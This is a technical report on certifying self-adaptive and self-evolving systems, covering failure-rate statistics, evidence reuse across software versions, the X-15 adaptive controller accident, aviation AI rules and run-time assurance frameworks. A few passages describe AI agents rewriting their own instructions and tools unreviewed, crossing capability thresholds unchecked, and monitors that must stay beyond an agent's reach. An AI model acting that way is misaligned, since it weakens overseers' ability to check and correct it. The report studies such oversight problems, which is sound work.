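# Standards and thresholds for systems that change themselves

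## Why certification assumes a system that stays the same

Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an accredited body, that a system meets stated requirements. Aircraft, many medical devices and some industrial machines need this finding before anyone may sell or use them, and it normally covers one design with specific parts and a specific software release. Some systems, however, change themselves. Some flight controllers retune themselves when an aircraft's behaviour shifts, some medical software can keep learning from new patients' data, and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can edit their own instructions, memory and tools. Engineers, regulators and developers have tried to write behavioural standards and numerical limits for such systems, but the methods they inherited suit products that do not change.

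A standard is a published set of requirements that a recognised body has agreed on. A certificate records that a particular product meets them. A threshold is a point on a scale at which a decision changes, such as the number of failures per hour above which an authority will not accept a device.

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) treats certification as a judgement that the risks of using a given system in a given context are acceptable. The judgement rests on claims about which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable, on evidence from analyses, reviews and tests, and on an argument that connects the two. The evidence is mainly what ties a certificate to one version of the system. Under DO-178B, the guidance for airborne software at the time, developers of the most critical code had to show through testing that each condition in every decision independently affected the decision's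 outcome. Those results apply to the code that was tested. If someone then edits the code, nobody yet knows whether they hold for the new version.

For this reason, traditional certification requires the software, the system around it and all the supporting documents in finished form. Standards also rely on each product being similar to earlier ones. According to Rushby, standards that prescribe particular tests work well where technology changes slowly, because long experience can then show that those tests are effective.

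### How far a system can change itself

A heating controller might measure how slowly a house warms up and, after a cold week, start the boiler at half past five instead of six. It adjusts only one number, and the manufacturer has already fixed the earliest start time and the highest water temperature. An engineer can test the controller at both ends of its range and have a fair idea of how it behaves in between.

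A spam filter that learns from its owner adjusts its internal weights each time the owner marks a message as junk. After a year, two copies of the same program may sort the same message differently, and the maker has tested neither copy in its present state.

Speech recognition on a phone often changes by retraining instead. The maker gathers recordings, trains a new model and sends it out overnight. That can alter behaviour more than a year of marked messages does, but people decide on the change, they can test the new model before release, and the model stays the same between releases. The most extreme cases are programs that rewrite their own code or instructions. An AI coding assistant may keep a file of working rules for itself, revise it after every job and write new tools. Its behaviour this week then depends on text it wrote last week, which perhaps no person has read.

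Definitions vary by field. In this report, a *self-adaptive* system adjusts its own settings or structure in use to keep meeting goals that others have set. The heating controller is an example. A *self-evolving* system changes its own behaviour in ways that nobody listed beforehand, by learning in use or by rewriting parts of itself. The spam filter and the coding assistant are examples. EU machinery law uses the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it. A *frozen* system, which US regulators also call "locked", may have learned from data during development but no longer changes once in use. The phone's speech model is frozen between releases.

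The line between self-adaptive and self-evolving systems is blurry, and some authors don't draw it. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, calls any system adaptive if it can change its behaviour while running, which includes both the boiler and the coding assistant. The distinction is still useful because people can test changes in advance if they can list them in advance.

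### Three kinds of threshold

People use the same name for numerical limits that serve different purposes in systems that change themselves. This report's division of those limits is a working convenience and does not come from any standard or statute.

A *performance threshold* is a numerical limit on behaviour, such as a maximum failure rate or a minimum accuracy. A *change threshold* is the size or kind of change beyond which a system must be reassessed. Under many building rules, for example, an owner may repaint a wall freely but needs a new permit to knock it down. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. A system can cross this threshold without anything having gone wrong. Some AI developers set capability thresholds for models that become good at AI research.

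Failure rates, change thresholds and capability tests all assume an identifiable version of the system. A measured failure rate applies to the version that was running during the measurement. A change threshold needs a baseline, and for a system that alters itself every night, it matters a great deal whether that baseline is the approved version or yesterday's. If each version is compared only with yesterday's, small changes can add up to a large one without ever exceeding the threshold. A capability test records what a model could do on the day of the test, so an agent that writes itself a new tool the next day may cross a capability threshold without anyone checking.

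### What a clean record proves

Performance thresholds have the best-developed mathematics, and it shows exactly where the assumption of sameness enters. Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials, with the same unknown probability *p* of failing in each. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose also that it never did fail. The 95% upper bound on *p* is then the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

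(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. Hence *np* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95% confidence, three hundred trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 1%, and three thousand support 0.1%. (For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.) The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run without failures would have had at most one chance in twenty, which is not a direct measure of how probable it is that the system is safe.

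The rule requires a very large number of trials when failures are rare. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. Their benchmark was the American road death rate in 2013, when 32,719 people died over nearly three trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they met this benchmark, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

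That figure is a lower bound, since it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that they were 20% better than human drivers, they would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about five centuries. More common events require much less driving. Showing that the cars match the human rate of reported crashes, 190 per 100 million miles, would take only 1.6 million crash-free miles, or about a month of driving.

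A bigger fleet shortens all these times. On the same schedule, 2,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in seven or eight months. But the formula holds only if *p* stays the same for all those miles, and few makers of driverless cars would leave their software unchanged for that long.

### When the software changes

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws the strict conclusion that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested, so every new version needs some road testing. Suppose the owner of the 100-car fleet issues an update each month. The cars cover about 1.8 million miles between updates, and the count restarts at zero with each new version. By the rule of three, a month without a death supports an upper bound of roughly 164 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate.

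Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer a partial reply in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They note that many driverless cars carry a simple safety subsystem, separate from the learned software, that can stop the vehicle. If that subsystem is what keeps the overall failure rate low, the rate might stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They present this only as a first approximation, because a change in the learned part also changes which failures the safety subsystem has to catch.

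When assessors rely on a system's old record after the system changes, they have to argue that the record still applies, and industry has several established forms of this argument. In transport safety a new system may be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, US medical regulators speak of "substantial equivalence", and some engineering standards accept that a component is "proven in use". Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, treat several such concepts as one family. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that engineers have long judged new mechanical equipment by the failure history of older equipment, and that this is harder to do with software. These arguments share the claim that the new system is no worse than the old. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir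 and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, these frameworks don't settle how much weight to give that claim, and in practice assessors often either keep all of the old record or discard all of it.

Zhao and colleagues worked out what lies in between, using a conservative form of Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior distribution, which states how probable the assessor thinks each possible failure rate is before any testing. Few assessors could honestly supply one. The conservative form needs only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend. It searches every prior consistent with those beliefs and takes the least favourable result.

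In one example, an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a self-driving car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Version A of its software then needs 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than a human driver's. When Version B replaces it, the number of further miles needed depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A. If the assessor is certain, A's record counts in full and B needs no miles of its own. B needs about 19 million miles without a death if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

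These totals depend heavily on the generous starting belief, so the pattern is more informative than the totals. With 10% prior confidence in the design instead of 90%, Version A alone would need 476 million miles. One percentage point of doubt about an update adds about ten months of driving for the 100-car fleet. If the assessor is only 80% confident that B is no worse than A, B needs more miles than A did. This is because that belief supports B less strongly than the assessor's direct confidence in the design supported A.

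More driving in A may not help either. In the least favourable case, the remaining doubt is that A may be almost perfect while B just misses the target, and every clean mile in A fits that possibility very well. Past a certain point, a longer clean record for A increases the mileage that B needs.

Confidence that the new version is "no worse" therefore has to come from something other than the old version's record. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%, which they take to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse. On their assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can then stand in for about 120 summer ones. The car itself does not change in this example, and they leave software updates to future work. An assessor can use weather and traffic data to judge a change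 of season, but somebody has to examine a change of software, and perhaps nobody has done so when a system has altered itself in use.

### Rushby's case for certifying at run time

Rushby concluded in 2008 that if a system changes while it is running, perhaps some of the examination should happen then too. This conclusion came from a trend in ordinary software, where developers were postponing decisions about a system's final configuration from design to assembly, loading, or even use. Adaptive systems go further and modify or create functions while running, so they never reach a final form that an assessor could examine.

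DO-178B specifies evidence but leaves the claims and the argument largely implicit, so it is hard to tell whether a given set of tests is meant to show that the testing was thorough, that the requirements were good or that the code does nothing unintended. This is tolerable while everyone can produce the prescribed evidence. Developers who cannot produce it need a substitute, and to choose one they have to know what the original evidence was for. Rushby therefore prefers an assurance case, a structured argument that sets out each claim with its evidence and assumptions. Once the assumptions are explicit, engineers can turn some of them into monitors, small programs that check during operation whether the assumptions still hold. Other monitors can look for behaviour that never occurred in testing, or for breaches of the safety claims themselves. In *Certifying for the Unexpected*, a set of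 slides from the same period, Rushby argues that adaptive systems move some of the design to run time, so some of the assurance case should move with it. *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* calls this "just-in-time" certification.

Rushby's examples come from airliners. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly after a sensor unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart program was designed on the assumption that at most one could be faulty. Earlier that year an Airbus A340 on its way to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. A computer had worked out the right commands for the pumps, but a fault kept the commands from reaching them. In both cases certified software was running in circumstances that its designers had assumed would not occur. Neither program had changed itself, however,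 so the incidents support monitoring in general more directly than they support certifying functions that appear at run time. Rushby argues for that kind of certification but does not report a trial of it.

He cautions that run-time checks add to assurance before deployment and do not replace it, and that they are mainly useful in conditions nobody planned for, such as severe structural damage. Monitoring can guarantee that something bad does not happen, but not that something good eventually will. Setting a deadline often solves this. A monitor can check the rule "the pumps should run at least once an hour", for example, which might have caught the A340's trouble. An automatic response can also do more harm than the fault. In 1997 the display computers of an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset themselves. The roll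 was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while recovering from it.

*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self Adaptive Systems* stresses that a system whose functions change must meet its requirements during the adaptation as well as before and after it. Run-time certification allows the function to change, but it still needs something fixed. The monitor and the list of properties it checks must stay the same, or at least stay out of the function's reach. A flight controller's architecture can provide this separation, but the separation is much less secure for an agent that can edit its own files.

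Other proposals make the authority responsible for the continuing work. Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, object that conventional certification examines a system at a single point in time and under a narrow set of conditions. They would first permit a drone to fly in daylight over countryside, extend the permission to towns or night flying as good evidence came in, and withdraw it if performance fell. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related statistical method, in which a maker deploys driverless cars in stages and each stage of safe operation tightens a conservative prediction for the next. Both schemes suit a system that changes slowly enough for the evidence about it to stay relevant. If a system rewrites itself every night, the problem of Version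 A and Version B returns with each rewrite.

Regulators and engineers can handle changes a system makes to itself in four broad ways. They can forbid them by freezing the system before approval and treating any later version as new. All the statistics above then apply, but the system loses whatever it would have gained by learning. They can limit changes to a range that someone has shown to be safe throughout, as with the heating controller. They can approve changes in advance by assessing a written plan for them along with the product. Or they can check each change as it comes, using a monitor, an assurance case that the system updates while running, or a test that each new version must pass. Only this last approach doesn't require anyone to foresee the change, but it makes safety depend on the quality of a check that may have to be repeated hundreds of times.

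## Adaptive flight control from the X-15 to current aviation rules

An aircraft steers by pushing on the air around it, so the same movement of the tail has a large effect in dense air at high speed and almost none at the edge of space. Automatic flight controllers have to allow for this. A typical controller compares how fast the aircraft is rotating with how fast the pilot wants it to rotate, and moves the tail in proportion to the difference. The *gain* is the number of degrees the tail moves for each degree per second of difference. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots and leads to another in the opposite direction, so the aircraft starts to oscillate.

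Engineers often use gain scheduling, in which they work out a suitable gain for each combination of speed and altitude before the aircraft flies, and the controller looks up the value it needs. An adaptive controller instead works out the gain in flight from the aircraft's own response. The US Air Force began studying the idea in 1956 and, after trials on ordinary jets, chose the X-15 for a harder test, which NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes. The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and dropped. In about 12 minutes of free flight, it could climb above 350,000 feet and glide back to land. The pressure of the oncoming air varied from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot.

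### How the MH-96 set its gain

Only the third of the three X-15s carried the adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. On the other two, pilots selected the gains themselves.

When the pilot moved the stick, a simple electronic model calculated how the aircraft should respond. In pitch (nose up or down), the model reached 63% of the commanded rate of rotation after half a second. The controller subtracted the measured rate from the model's rate, multiplied the difference by the gain and used the result to move the tail.

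A separate circuit, the gain changer, set the gain by looking for the first signs of instability. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct its rule as

*y* = |*F*(δ)| − *k*

Here δ is the controller's output, *F* is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and *k* is the largest oscillation the designers would accept. The gain rose when *y* was negative and fell when *y* was positive, so it climbed until the system was just about to oscillate. NASA's engineers called this value the critical gain. If the aircraft descended into air that made the tail twice as effective, the critical gain would roughly halve, and the gain changer was supposed to lower the gain to match.

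This method did not need airspeed measurements or accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In a simulator, pilots could use it to fly versions of the X-15 so unstable that nobody could control them unaided. In flight, they rated it about equal to the fixed-gain systems in most phases and better in thin air. During re-entry, it damped out most of the aircraft's swaying before the air loads became heavy.

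The controller also hid changes and faults in the aircraft from the pilot. It compensated for a misaligned engine, a shifted centre of gravity, and the change of trim when the landing gear came down, which pilots normally rely on as a sign that the gear has moved. Pilots generally didn't notice failed electronic components either, partly because the gain adjusted to make up for them.

The gain was away from its critical value most of the time. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's inputs could push it too low. On re-entry it tended to stay too high because of slack in the mechanical linkage to the tail. The gain had climbed to its maximum in thin air and should have come down as the air thickened, but the slack absorbed small movements, so the gain changer had no oscillation to detect. When the first disturbance large enough to take up the slack occurred, the gain was already well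 above the stable limit.

Large stick movements could cause a worse failure. The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, so they lagged when the controller commanded a faster rate, which weakened the damping. Large, slow signals also saturated the electronics and masked the faster oscillation that the gain changer was meant to detect, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. As a result, the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch had taken all the available movement.

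### The loss of the third X-15

Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 on 15 November 1967. A probe in its wingtip pod was operating at high altitude for the first time. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timed sequence of events after the launch at 10:30:07.

One minute into the flight, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's electric motor began to arc in the thin air, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments, and switched his main attitude indicator to a precision mode that pilots seldom used. He then rocked the wings, as planned, so a camera could scan the horizon. The rocking went two or three times further than planned, according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, and the nose started to drift to the right. At the top of the climb, at 266,000 feet, the aircraft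 was pointing 15 degrees off course.

At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail to work. He was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he did this, but the evidence indicates he forgot. His steering also suggests he was reading the attitude indicator as if it were in its normal mode. The drift resumed, and within half a minute the aircraft was descending with its nose at right angles to its flight path. The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading. At 10:33:25 the controller told Adams that he was "a little bit high" but in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later Adams reported a spin.

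The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving at about 45 degrees. It was still at 118,000 feet, which gave Adams a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits at maximum speed. The air was thickening rapidly, so the pitch gain needed to come down, but the oscillation kept the gain changer from reducing it. NASA's 1971 report identifies this as the same saturation problem that had appeared on the earlier flights. Loads passed 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams was killed.

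The accident board attributed the drift off course to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and it attributed the break-up to the MH-96. NASA reopened the case decades later, when designers of new spacecraft were again considering adaptive control. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

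Barshi and colleagues, who also worked on that review, give more weight to managers and ground staff. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. Managers had not required environmental tests for equipment they did not consider critical to flight. The probe had flown without trouble at lower altitudes, and its designers assumed it would work everywhere else (NASA, 2015). Ground staff could see that the telemetry had become erratic and that its altitude readings disagreed with the radar. One of them told the flight controller that Adams was having trouble controlling the aircraft, but nobody warned Adams. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground staff had aborted the mission at that stage.

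The MH-96's oscillation destroyed an aircraft that had already survived the spin, although the controller did not start the accident. Switching it off would probably have prevented the loss. NASA already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, and the 64 earlier flights without a loss were weak evidence that this was harmless. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the loss rate was still about 5% per flight.

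Jeb Orr, an engineer on the NASA review, argues that a method from the early twentieth century was better suited to finding the problem. Describing-function analysis replaces a nonlinear part of the system, such as an actuator with a speed limit, with an approximate gain *N*(*A*) that depends on the size *A* of the oscillation passing through it. If *G* represents the rest of the loop, an oscillation of that size can sustain itself at a frequency ω where

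*N*(*A*) *G*(*j*ω) = −1

At that point the signal returns around the loop at its original size and in the phase that keeps the motion going. Orr says designers who relied only on simulation might never have found the case, since a simulation covers only the conditions someone chooses to run.

Dydek and colleagues reproduced much of the accident in a simulation. When they cut the effectiveness of one tail surface by 80% at 80 seconds, the simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off course, departed from its planned path and went into a spin, while the gain oscillated. They then designed a modern adaptive controller that explicitly accounts for the limits on the tail's movement and has a mathematical proof of stability. It recovered from the same fault. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller, but this goes too far. They had no recorded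 data from the flight, they assumed the 80% loss, and the real electrical disturbance had stopped 44 seconds before the fatal oscillation began. Their simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing rocking and the recovery from the spin. A stability proof covers only the faults included in its equations, and nobody had expected the probe to arc.

### Later flights

NASA returned to adaptive control in the 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B. In the second series of experiments, a neural network adjusted its weights in flight and added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. The engineers limited those corrections, and the aircraft could revert to its ordinary control laws. To test the network, they simulated damage, for example by holding one half of the horizontal tail fixed. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but it also made the aircraft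 tend to oscillate in roll as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's motion reinforced each other.

NASA chose a much more modest design for its Space Launch System rocket. The main controller has fixed gains, and an adaptive part raises the overall gain if the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it if unwanted frequencies appear. The designers kept the algorithm simple enough to relate directly to classical stability margins. In 2013, an F/A-18 fighter flew more than 100 trajectories with this software, imitating the rocket's slow pitching motion. NASA also reviewed launch vehicle failures from 1990 to 2002 and estimated that better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of those that began with some other malfunction. This estimate is a good reason to want adaptation, although it covers advanced guidance and control in general.

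### Fixed code and one failure in a billion hours

Airliners still use scheduled gains. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that after five decades of research no controller that learned in flight had reached commercial use, and attributed this to the certification process. A later study published by the FAA, the US aviation authority, still described adaptive software's use in aviation as limited. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) examined the difficulty for NASA in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*. They wrote that civil certification assumes that, before a system enters service, developers can specify its correct behaviour completely and verify it.

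Under DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, developers of critical software trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to a requirement so that nothing unexplained remains. They also measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. A software version of the MH-96 could satisfy much of this, because a changing gain does not alter the program. But tests that execute every line can still miss the combination of high gain, slack linkage and thickening air that made the X-15 unstable.

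The mismatch is greater with a neural network. Its code may be little more than a loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up, so a single test could run all of it. But the network's behaviour depends on the weights, and no requirement states what any particular weight should be. Developers can at least test a frozen network with the weights it will have in service, which is impossible if the weights change in flight.

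Numerical safety targets don't solve this problem. For large airliners, the authorities expect a catastrophic failure condition to have an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this through operation alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 82 years to fly that many hours.

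Engineers calculate failure rates for aircraft hardware from the known rates of its components and the chance that several fail together. For software, DO-178C instead requires more rigorous development as the consequences of an error become more serious, and the authorities accept that rigour in place of a failure rate. This rigour gives less assurance about a controller that learns in service, because part of its behaviour is learned after development has finished.

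Aviation authorities have started mostly with frozen AI systems, which do not change in operation. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA calls these "learned" AI and treats "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation, as a different assurance problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) left learning in operation out of the guidance in its 2024 concept paper, which it followed with a formal rule proposal in 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, limited the planned first issue of their joint AI standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to models trained before installation. The roadmap, concept paper and joint standard do not permanently ban controllers that learn in flight, but they give manufacturers no way to certify one.

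*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes extending permission to drones in stages, and letting developers send a learning system back a stage to redesign it. This would not solve the problem of a flight controller that has to adapt within seconds of losing part of a wing, because nobody would have time to review its new behaviour before the aircraft depended on it.

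### Whether a certified backup is enough

Some engineers would leave the adaptive controller uncertified and back it up with a simple, certified one. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes a version called the Simplex architecture, from the computer scientist Lui Sha. The adaptive controller flies the aircraft as long as the aircraft stays inside a safe region. A monitor tracks a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the aircraft's motion. Under a stable controller, this number keeps falling until the motion dies away, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If designers know that the backup can bring the aircraft under control from any state in which the number is below some limit, the monitor can switch to the backup whenever the number approaches that limit. There is then no need to restrict what the adaptive controller learns.

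This is a strong answer for an undamaged aircraft. The authority still has to examine the backup, the monitor and the switch between the controllers, but all three are fixed, and Rushby thinks engineers more or less know how to analyse such an arrangement.

The main safety argument for adaptive control concerns damaged aircraft, but the designers calculated the monitor's safe region for an intact one. Once part of the tail is missing, the backup may be unable to recover from states that the monitor still classifies as safe, and the adaptive controller may need to fly in ways that the monitor would block. Removing the limit after damage would free the adaptive controller, but a pilot or an automatic system would first have to determine that the aircraft is damaged. Rushby considers an automatic switch impossible to certify and doubts that pilots would use a manual one. The NF-15B flights left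 this question open because the damage was simulated and the engineers could always fall back on an intact aircraft.

The X-15 accident also shows how a fallback can fail. Adams took manual control but left the MH-96 running, and it kept moving the tail surfaces he needed. A usable backup has to disconnect the adaptive controller from the actuators completely, while the aircraft is still recoverable. Even then, the adaptive controller can go uncertified only if the backup can fly the aircraft safely by itself. Otherwise, safety depends on the adaptive controller, and someone has to show that it works.

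## Software that checks its own changes while running

When a controller has to adapt within seconds, a person has no time to review its changes, so some computer scientists have tried to automate the review. In their designs, the software looks for a new configuration when something goes wrong, checks the candidates against fixed requirements and adds the result to its own assurance case. They tested these designs on an underwater survey vehicle and a currency-trading service, which are less demanding cases than a damaged aircraft because both can simply stop.

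### The monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop

Most of this research divides a self-adaptive system into two parts. The controlled system does the work, such as steering a vehicle or placing orders. A separate controller watches and reconfigures it by repeating four steps, known as MAPE. The controller *monitors* the system and its surroundings through sensors. It *analyses* whether the requirements still hold and, if they don't, which other configuration would satisfy them. It then *plans* the steps to reach that configuration and *executes* them.

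All four steps share a store of knowledge, which holds the requirements and a model of the controlled system. The model lets the controller calculate what a configuration would do before trying it. If a sensor slows down, for instance, the controller enters the new speed in the model and calculates the effects of every setting it could choose.

De Lemos, Garlan and colleagues, in *Software Engineering for Self-adaptive Systems*, suggest dividing the checking in a similar way. Engineers could verify at design time that a range of behaviour is safe, and the running system would then only have to check that its next change keeps it within that range.

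### What ENTRUST settles before deployment

ENTRUST is a detailed attempt to maintain an assurance case through such changes. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues developed the method in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2018) because earlier research had mostly produced evidence about single aspects of a self-adaptive system, without an argument connecting that evidence. ENTRUST has five stages before the system starts work and two that repeat while it runs.

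Engineers begin by modelling each of the controller's four steps as a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks and rules for moving between them. They also model the controlled system, leaving blanks for values that nobody can know in advance, such as how fast a sensor will be working at a given time.

Engineers then verify the controller with the model checker UPPAAL, a program that explores every state a model can reach. Calinescu and colleagues list nine properties that any ENTRUST controller should have. For example, it must never deadlock, and whenever the system violates its requirements, the controller must eventually produce a plan and carry it out. Engineers also verify a fallback for when the controller finds no acceptable configuration in time. In the two case studies, UPPAAL typically took several minutes to check each property, and always less than 12.

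The third stage produces an unfinished assurance case, drawn in a standard notation that breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. The top claim is that the system meets its requirements at all times. The claims below it are that the current configuration meets each requirement, that the controller will find another configuration when one is needed, and that reconfiguring does not introduce errors. Engineers can already attach the UPPAAL results for the controller and the fallback. They leave blanks for the current configuration and for the results showing that it meets the other requirements.

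To assemble the controller, they load the verified automata into a small interpreter that runs them directly. This avoids translating the automata into ordinary code, which could introduce mistakes. Finally, they deploy the system in its fallback configuration, because the assurance case already covers that one.

### A sensor fault underwater

The main example is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that all measure the same property of the water, such as its salinity. The vehicle should take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 metres, and its sensors should use no more than 120 joules over that distance. Among the configurations that meet both requirements, the controller should choose the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy use and travel time. If it can't find a suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate,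 it must stop the vehicle.

Sensor 1 takes five measurements a second at 3 joules each. Sensors 2 and 3 each take four a second, at 2.4 and 2.1 joules per measurement respectively. The vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on when sensor 3 degrades to one measurement a second. If the vehicle kept the same speed and sensors, it would collect only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres.

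The controller enters the new rate in its model, a Markov chain in which each sensor takes readings at random times with a given average rate. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the average number of accurate measurements *M* and the average energy *E* over 10 metres. Leaving aside the energy for switching sensors on and off, these come to roughly

*M* ≈ (10/*s*) × Σ *r*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

*E* ≈ (10/*s*) × Σ *r*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

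Here *s* is the speed, and the sums run over the sensors that are on. For each sensor, *r*ᵢ is its measurement rate, *p*ᵢ is the share of its measurements that are accurate enough at speed *s*, and *e*ᵢ is the energy per measurement.

The controller considers 147 configurations, which combine the seven ways to have at least one of three sensors on with 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. It discards those that break either limit and ranks the rest by *E* + 200/*s*. The configuration with the lowest result uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. The vehicle then covers 10 metres in about 3.1 seconds, during which the two sensors take about 28 readings and use about 77 joules, plus the energy for switching. PRISM calculates that 21 of the readings will be accurate on average. To adopt this configuration, the controller switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off and then raises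 the speed. Checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop, or under 10 milliseconds each.

The controller can now complete the assurance case. It writes the new configuration into the open claims, attaches the result for each requirement, including the figure of 21 measurements, and stores this version of the argument. The part about the fallback does not change. An auditor can later look up the justification for any past configuration, and in a supervised system an operator can approve a major change before it takes effect.

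Sometimes no configuration meets both limits, as would happen if the vehicle had to take more than 50 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The controller would then stop the vehicle and record the calculations that ruled out the alternatives. The two-second limit is meant to keep the vehicle from travelling more than 10 metres without adequate measurements, even at the highest speed considered.

Calinescu and colleagues ran the vehicle through 2,100 seconds of simulated faults and recoveries. When sensors 2 and 3 both degraded, it slowed to 2.1 metres per second and used sensor 1 alone, briefly switching the others on at intervals to check whether they had recovered. With its original settings, it would have collected seven accurate measurements per 10 metres during the double fault.

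The second case study is a prototype of a trading system used by a European currency broker. It relies on six online services, including one that watches exchange rates and one that places orders, and can choose between two providers for each, so there are 64 configurations. At least 90% of its runs must succeed, and the services may take no more than five seconds in total. When the exchange-rate provider's reliability fell from 97.6% to 90%, the controller switched to a more expensive provider, then switched back after the first one recovered. PRISM calculated a success rate of 92.6% for the configuration in use after the switch back. The checks took less than two seconds. If they exceed that limit, the system skips the order.

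### What the run-time evidence depends on

The 21 measurements are an average that PRISM calculated from a model, whereas the requirement was for at least 20 in *every* 10 metres. Since the model assumes that readings arrive at random times, an average of 21 would leave roughly a third of the 10-metre stretches with fewer than 20. The controller satisfied its formula, but the formula is weaker than the written requirement. Engineers could instead require a minimum probability of reaching 20, but the vehicle would then have to go slower or use more energy. Calinescu and colleagues leave the translation of requirements into formulas to the wider safety case, outside ENTRUST.

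The fallback has a similar gap. UPPAAL verified that once the analysis has run for more than two seconds, the controller will *eventually* plan for zero speed, but the verified property sets no deadline for doing so. Whether the vehicle then stops depends on its control software, which Calinescu and colleagues assume to be correct.

A more serious problem is that the model may no longer match the vehicle. In this example the monitor responds only to changes in the sensors' measurement rates. If a sensor kept measuring at its normal rate but drifted out of calibration, the controller would do nothing, and the assurance case would still contain the figure of 21. The model could represent all the faults in the vehicle experiments, so the experiments are good evidence that the loop works when the model is right, but they don't show what happens when it is wrong.

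The researchers propose to keep correcting the model. Calinescu and colleagues cite methods for building such models from a system's logs and for updating their parameters from observations. In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) list "model drift" among the uncertainties that a system must track throughout its life, and they expect people to keep contributing evidence alongside the system. Correcting the model helps with any quantity the system can measure. For example, the vehicle might catch a badly calibrated sensor by comparing it with the other two, but only if somebody had thought to include that comparison.

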